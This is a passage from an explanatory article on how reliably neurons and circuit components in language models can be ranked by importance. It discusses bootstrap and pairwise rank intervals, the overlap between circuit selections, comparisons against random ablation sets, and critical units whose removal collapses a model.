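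A better test would run the network in 32-bit arithmetic, use a logit difference as the score, and choose a few hundred top-ranked neurons on one set of inputs. It would then ablate each of them, and an equal number of random neurons, on two new sets of several thousand inputs. If the top-ranked neurons' effects still failed to repeat, Mishra's conclusion would be much stronger. Either way, the advice to measure neurons in groups is sensible for someone who plans to prune thousands of them from a reasoning model.

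### An interval of ranks

To bootstrap a ranking, one draws a new sample of the same size from the original inputs, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. One then averages each unit's effects over the new sample and ranks the units again. After at least 100 repetitions, the middle 95% of a unit's ranks gives a rough interval for its rank.

*Simultaneous Confidence Intervals for Ranks With Application to Ranking Institutions* (2018) warns that ordinary bootstrap intervals can miss the true ranks when scores are tied or nearly tied. The bootstrap starts from the observed scores, so if one of two equal units came out ahead by luck, it will also lead in most of the new samples.

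A safer method compares every pair of units and ranks one above the other only if their averages differ by more than chance would explain. A unit's best possible rank is then one more than the number of units clearly above it, and its worst is the total number of units minus the number clearly below it. The table shows these ranks for the six-unit network under zero ablation, assuming 100 inputs and units that vary independently apart from the shared term.

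| Unit | Average effect over the data | Standard deviation over inputs | Interval of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 5 | 0.01 | 1 |
| A | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 0.5 | 3–6 |
| D | 0.75 | 1.3 | 3–6 |
| E | 0.75 | 1.3 | 3–6 |
| C | 0.67 | 1.49 | 3–6 |

Six units form 15 pairs, so the difference between two units has to exceed about 2.85 standard errors to separate them with 95% confidence across all pairs. *Confident Feature Ranking* (2023) explains that intervals must hold jointly if one intends to pick the top items afterwards, and that this makes them wide. Separating B from D and E would take about 250 inputs, and separating C from D would take around 4,600. No number of inputs can separate D from E, because their effects are equal.

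*An improvement of Tukey's HSD with application to ranking institutions* (2017) gives tied items a shared set of ranks, since any order among them is arbitrary. The same convention suits hidden units. The ranking above would read "F first, A second, and B, C, D and E tied for third to sixth". Units whose effects are below the noise floor should also share one set of ranks. If a cutoff falls inside a tied group, researchers should say so and repeat the later analysis with a different selection of units from that group.

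Comparing all pairs of neurons is too strict for a whole language model. With 250,880 neurons, two averages would have to differ by about seven standard errors to count as different. It is better to choose a shortlist of neurons using some of the inputs and compute the intervals on the others.

### Steady at the top, arbitrary in the middle

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) measured how much importance varies across inputs. They scored connections between attention heads and MLP blocks, so their numbers may not hold for hidden units. In GPT-2 small, the exact effect of a connection typically had a standard deviation of about half its mean. With first-order estimates, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

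Méloux and colleagues attribute the increase to noise from the gradient, but that is only part of the explanation. The estimates generally varied less than the exact effects in absolute terms, but their means were smaller by a larger proportion, so their relative variation was higher. Ordering connections still depends on relative variation. If two connections' averages differ by 10% and they vary independently, it takes about 200 inputs to separate them by two standard errors when the standard deviation is half the mean, and about 800 when it equals the mean.

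They also redrew the inputs 100 times for GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, and selected the important connections each time. On average, two selections shared 56% of all the connections that appeared in either. This overlap ranged from 33% to 100%, depending on the model and task. They tentatively suggest 80% overlap as the minimum for calling a selection stable.

Newly generated datasets gave a higher overlap of 79%, and rephrased prompts gave 80%. New samples of the same size should vary about as much as bootstrap samples, so these datasets probably differed in some other way, such as size or difficulty. Rephrasing can have a larger effect, since Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, find that prompts with different templates tend to activate different parts of a model. A better estimator reduced the variation between samples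 in their study, but it can't make a model use the same components for different templates.

Méloux and colleagues provide the clearest evidence about the middle of a ranking. They selected important connections in GPT-2 small 330 times for the task of completing a year, varying both the methods and the data. The four most frequent connections each appeared in 83–92% of the selections. The tenth appeared in 62% and the fiftieth in 49%, so the ranks between them depended heavily on the details of the analysis. About 32,000 of the 32,491 connections never appeared. One selection can therefore identify a few of the most important connections and a very large number of unimportant ones, but the order it gives the rest is close to arbitrary.

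### Random sets of the same size

Removing any large set of units does some damage, so removing the top units should do more damage than removing random sets. If b of m random sets do at least as much damage as the selected set, the probability of doing that much damage by chance is about (b + 1)/(m + 1).

Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, ran this test on OpenCoder-1.5B, a language model for code. For each of 16 Python elements, such as "try", Wilam selected the 5% of neurons whose activations responded most to it, set them to zero and measured the loss at tokens that the grammar determines. By the end of training, 8 of the 16 selected sets raised this loss more than any of the 320 random sets did, compared with only 2 at an early checkpoint.

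The number of random sets limits how small a probability the test can produce. With 320 sets, the smallest possible probability is 1/321. Multiplying it by 16 to allow for the 16 comparisons gives 0.0498, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. With 200 sets, no result could have fallen below that threshold.

Some of the random sets did enormous damage because they included a few crucial neurons. The spread of the random results kept growing as Wilam drew more sets, so it was useless as a unit of measurement. *Denoising Models Develop Human-Like Perceptual Illusion Representations Across Architectures* (2026) shows a similar pattern. Removing 140 selected channels from an image model reduced a response to visual illusions by 43.8%, while removing random sets reduced it by 4.7% on average across 500 sets, with a standard deviation of 12.6 points. About eight random sets in 1,000 matched the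 selected channels, compared with about one in 1,000 expected under a normal distribution. Counting the random sets that do as well as the selected channels is therefore safer than measuring the difference in standard deviations.

The random sets should also resemble the selected one. Yavuz drew control neurons from the same layers and, for one task, added controls with high activations but low estimated effects. Without high-activation controls, zero ablation favours any method that picks very active neurons. Even a well-matched test does not check the order within the selected set, whose effect may come from only a few units.

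### The leaders on new inputs

The units at the top of a noisy ranking are partly there by luck, so their measured effects usually shrink on new inputs. If the reliability is 0.5, a top unit's measured effect should fall about halfway to the average. Only the new measurement gives a fair estimate of the unit's effect.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* selected neurons on 1,000 examples per task and tested them on 200 others. The core neurons for a task, which ranked in the top 10% on at least half of its examples, made up only about 4% of the top 10% on a typical example. Yet setting them to zero on the new examples lowered accuracy more than zeroing matched random sets did, and the difference was about half of the models' original accuracy. The exception was completing sentences with a name, where zeroing the core neurons left accuracy unchanged.

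A few units can be far more stable than that. In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of units whose removal makes a language model collapse. They ranked units by how much adding noise to the input changed each unit's activation, then removed them cumulatively from the top. In each of 21 models, they found the same critical units with any text longer than ten tokens. In three models they checked at 16, 32 and 64 bits, removing these units had almost the same effect at each precision. In the model Mishra studied, removing 23 units raised perplexity from 61 to about 1,280.

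Most of these critical units are outputs of an MLP block's last weight matrix, so they are not hidden units. But Qin and colleagues also removed the ten top-ranked units from the earlier part of the MLP blocks, where setting a value to zero turns off a hidden unit. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, this raised perplexity from 17.9 to 73.6, a rise in loss of 1.4, which is too large for rounding error to hide.

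It can be clear which units are most important but unclear how to order them. In the same model, removing any one of the four critical units raised perplexity only to between 18.1 and 18.5, while removing all four raised it to 1.6 million. These four belong at the top as a group, and the small differences between their individual effects are a poor reason to rank one above another.
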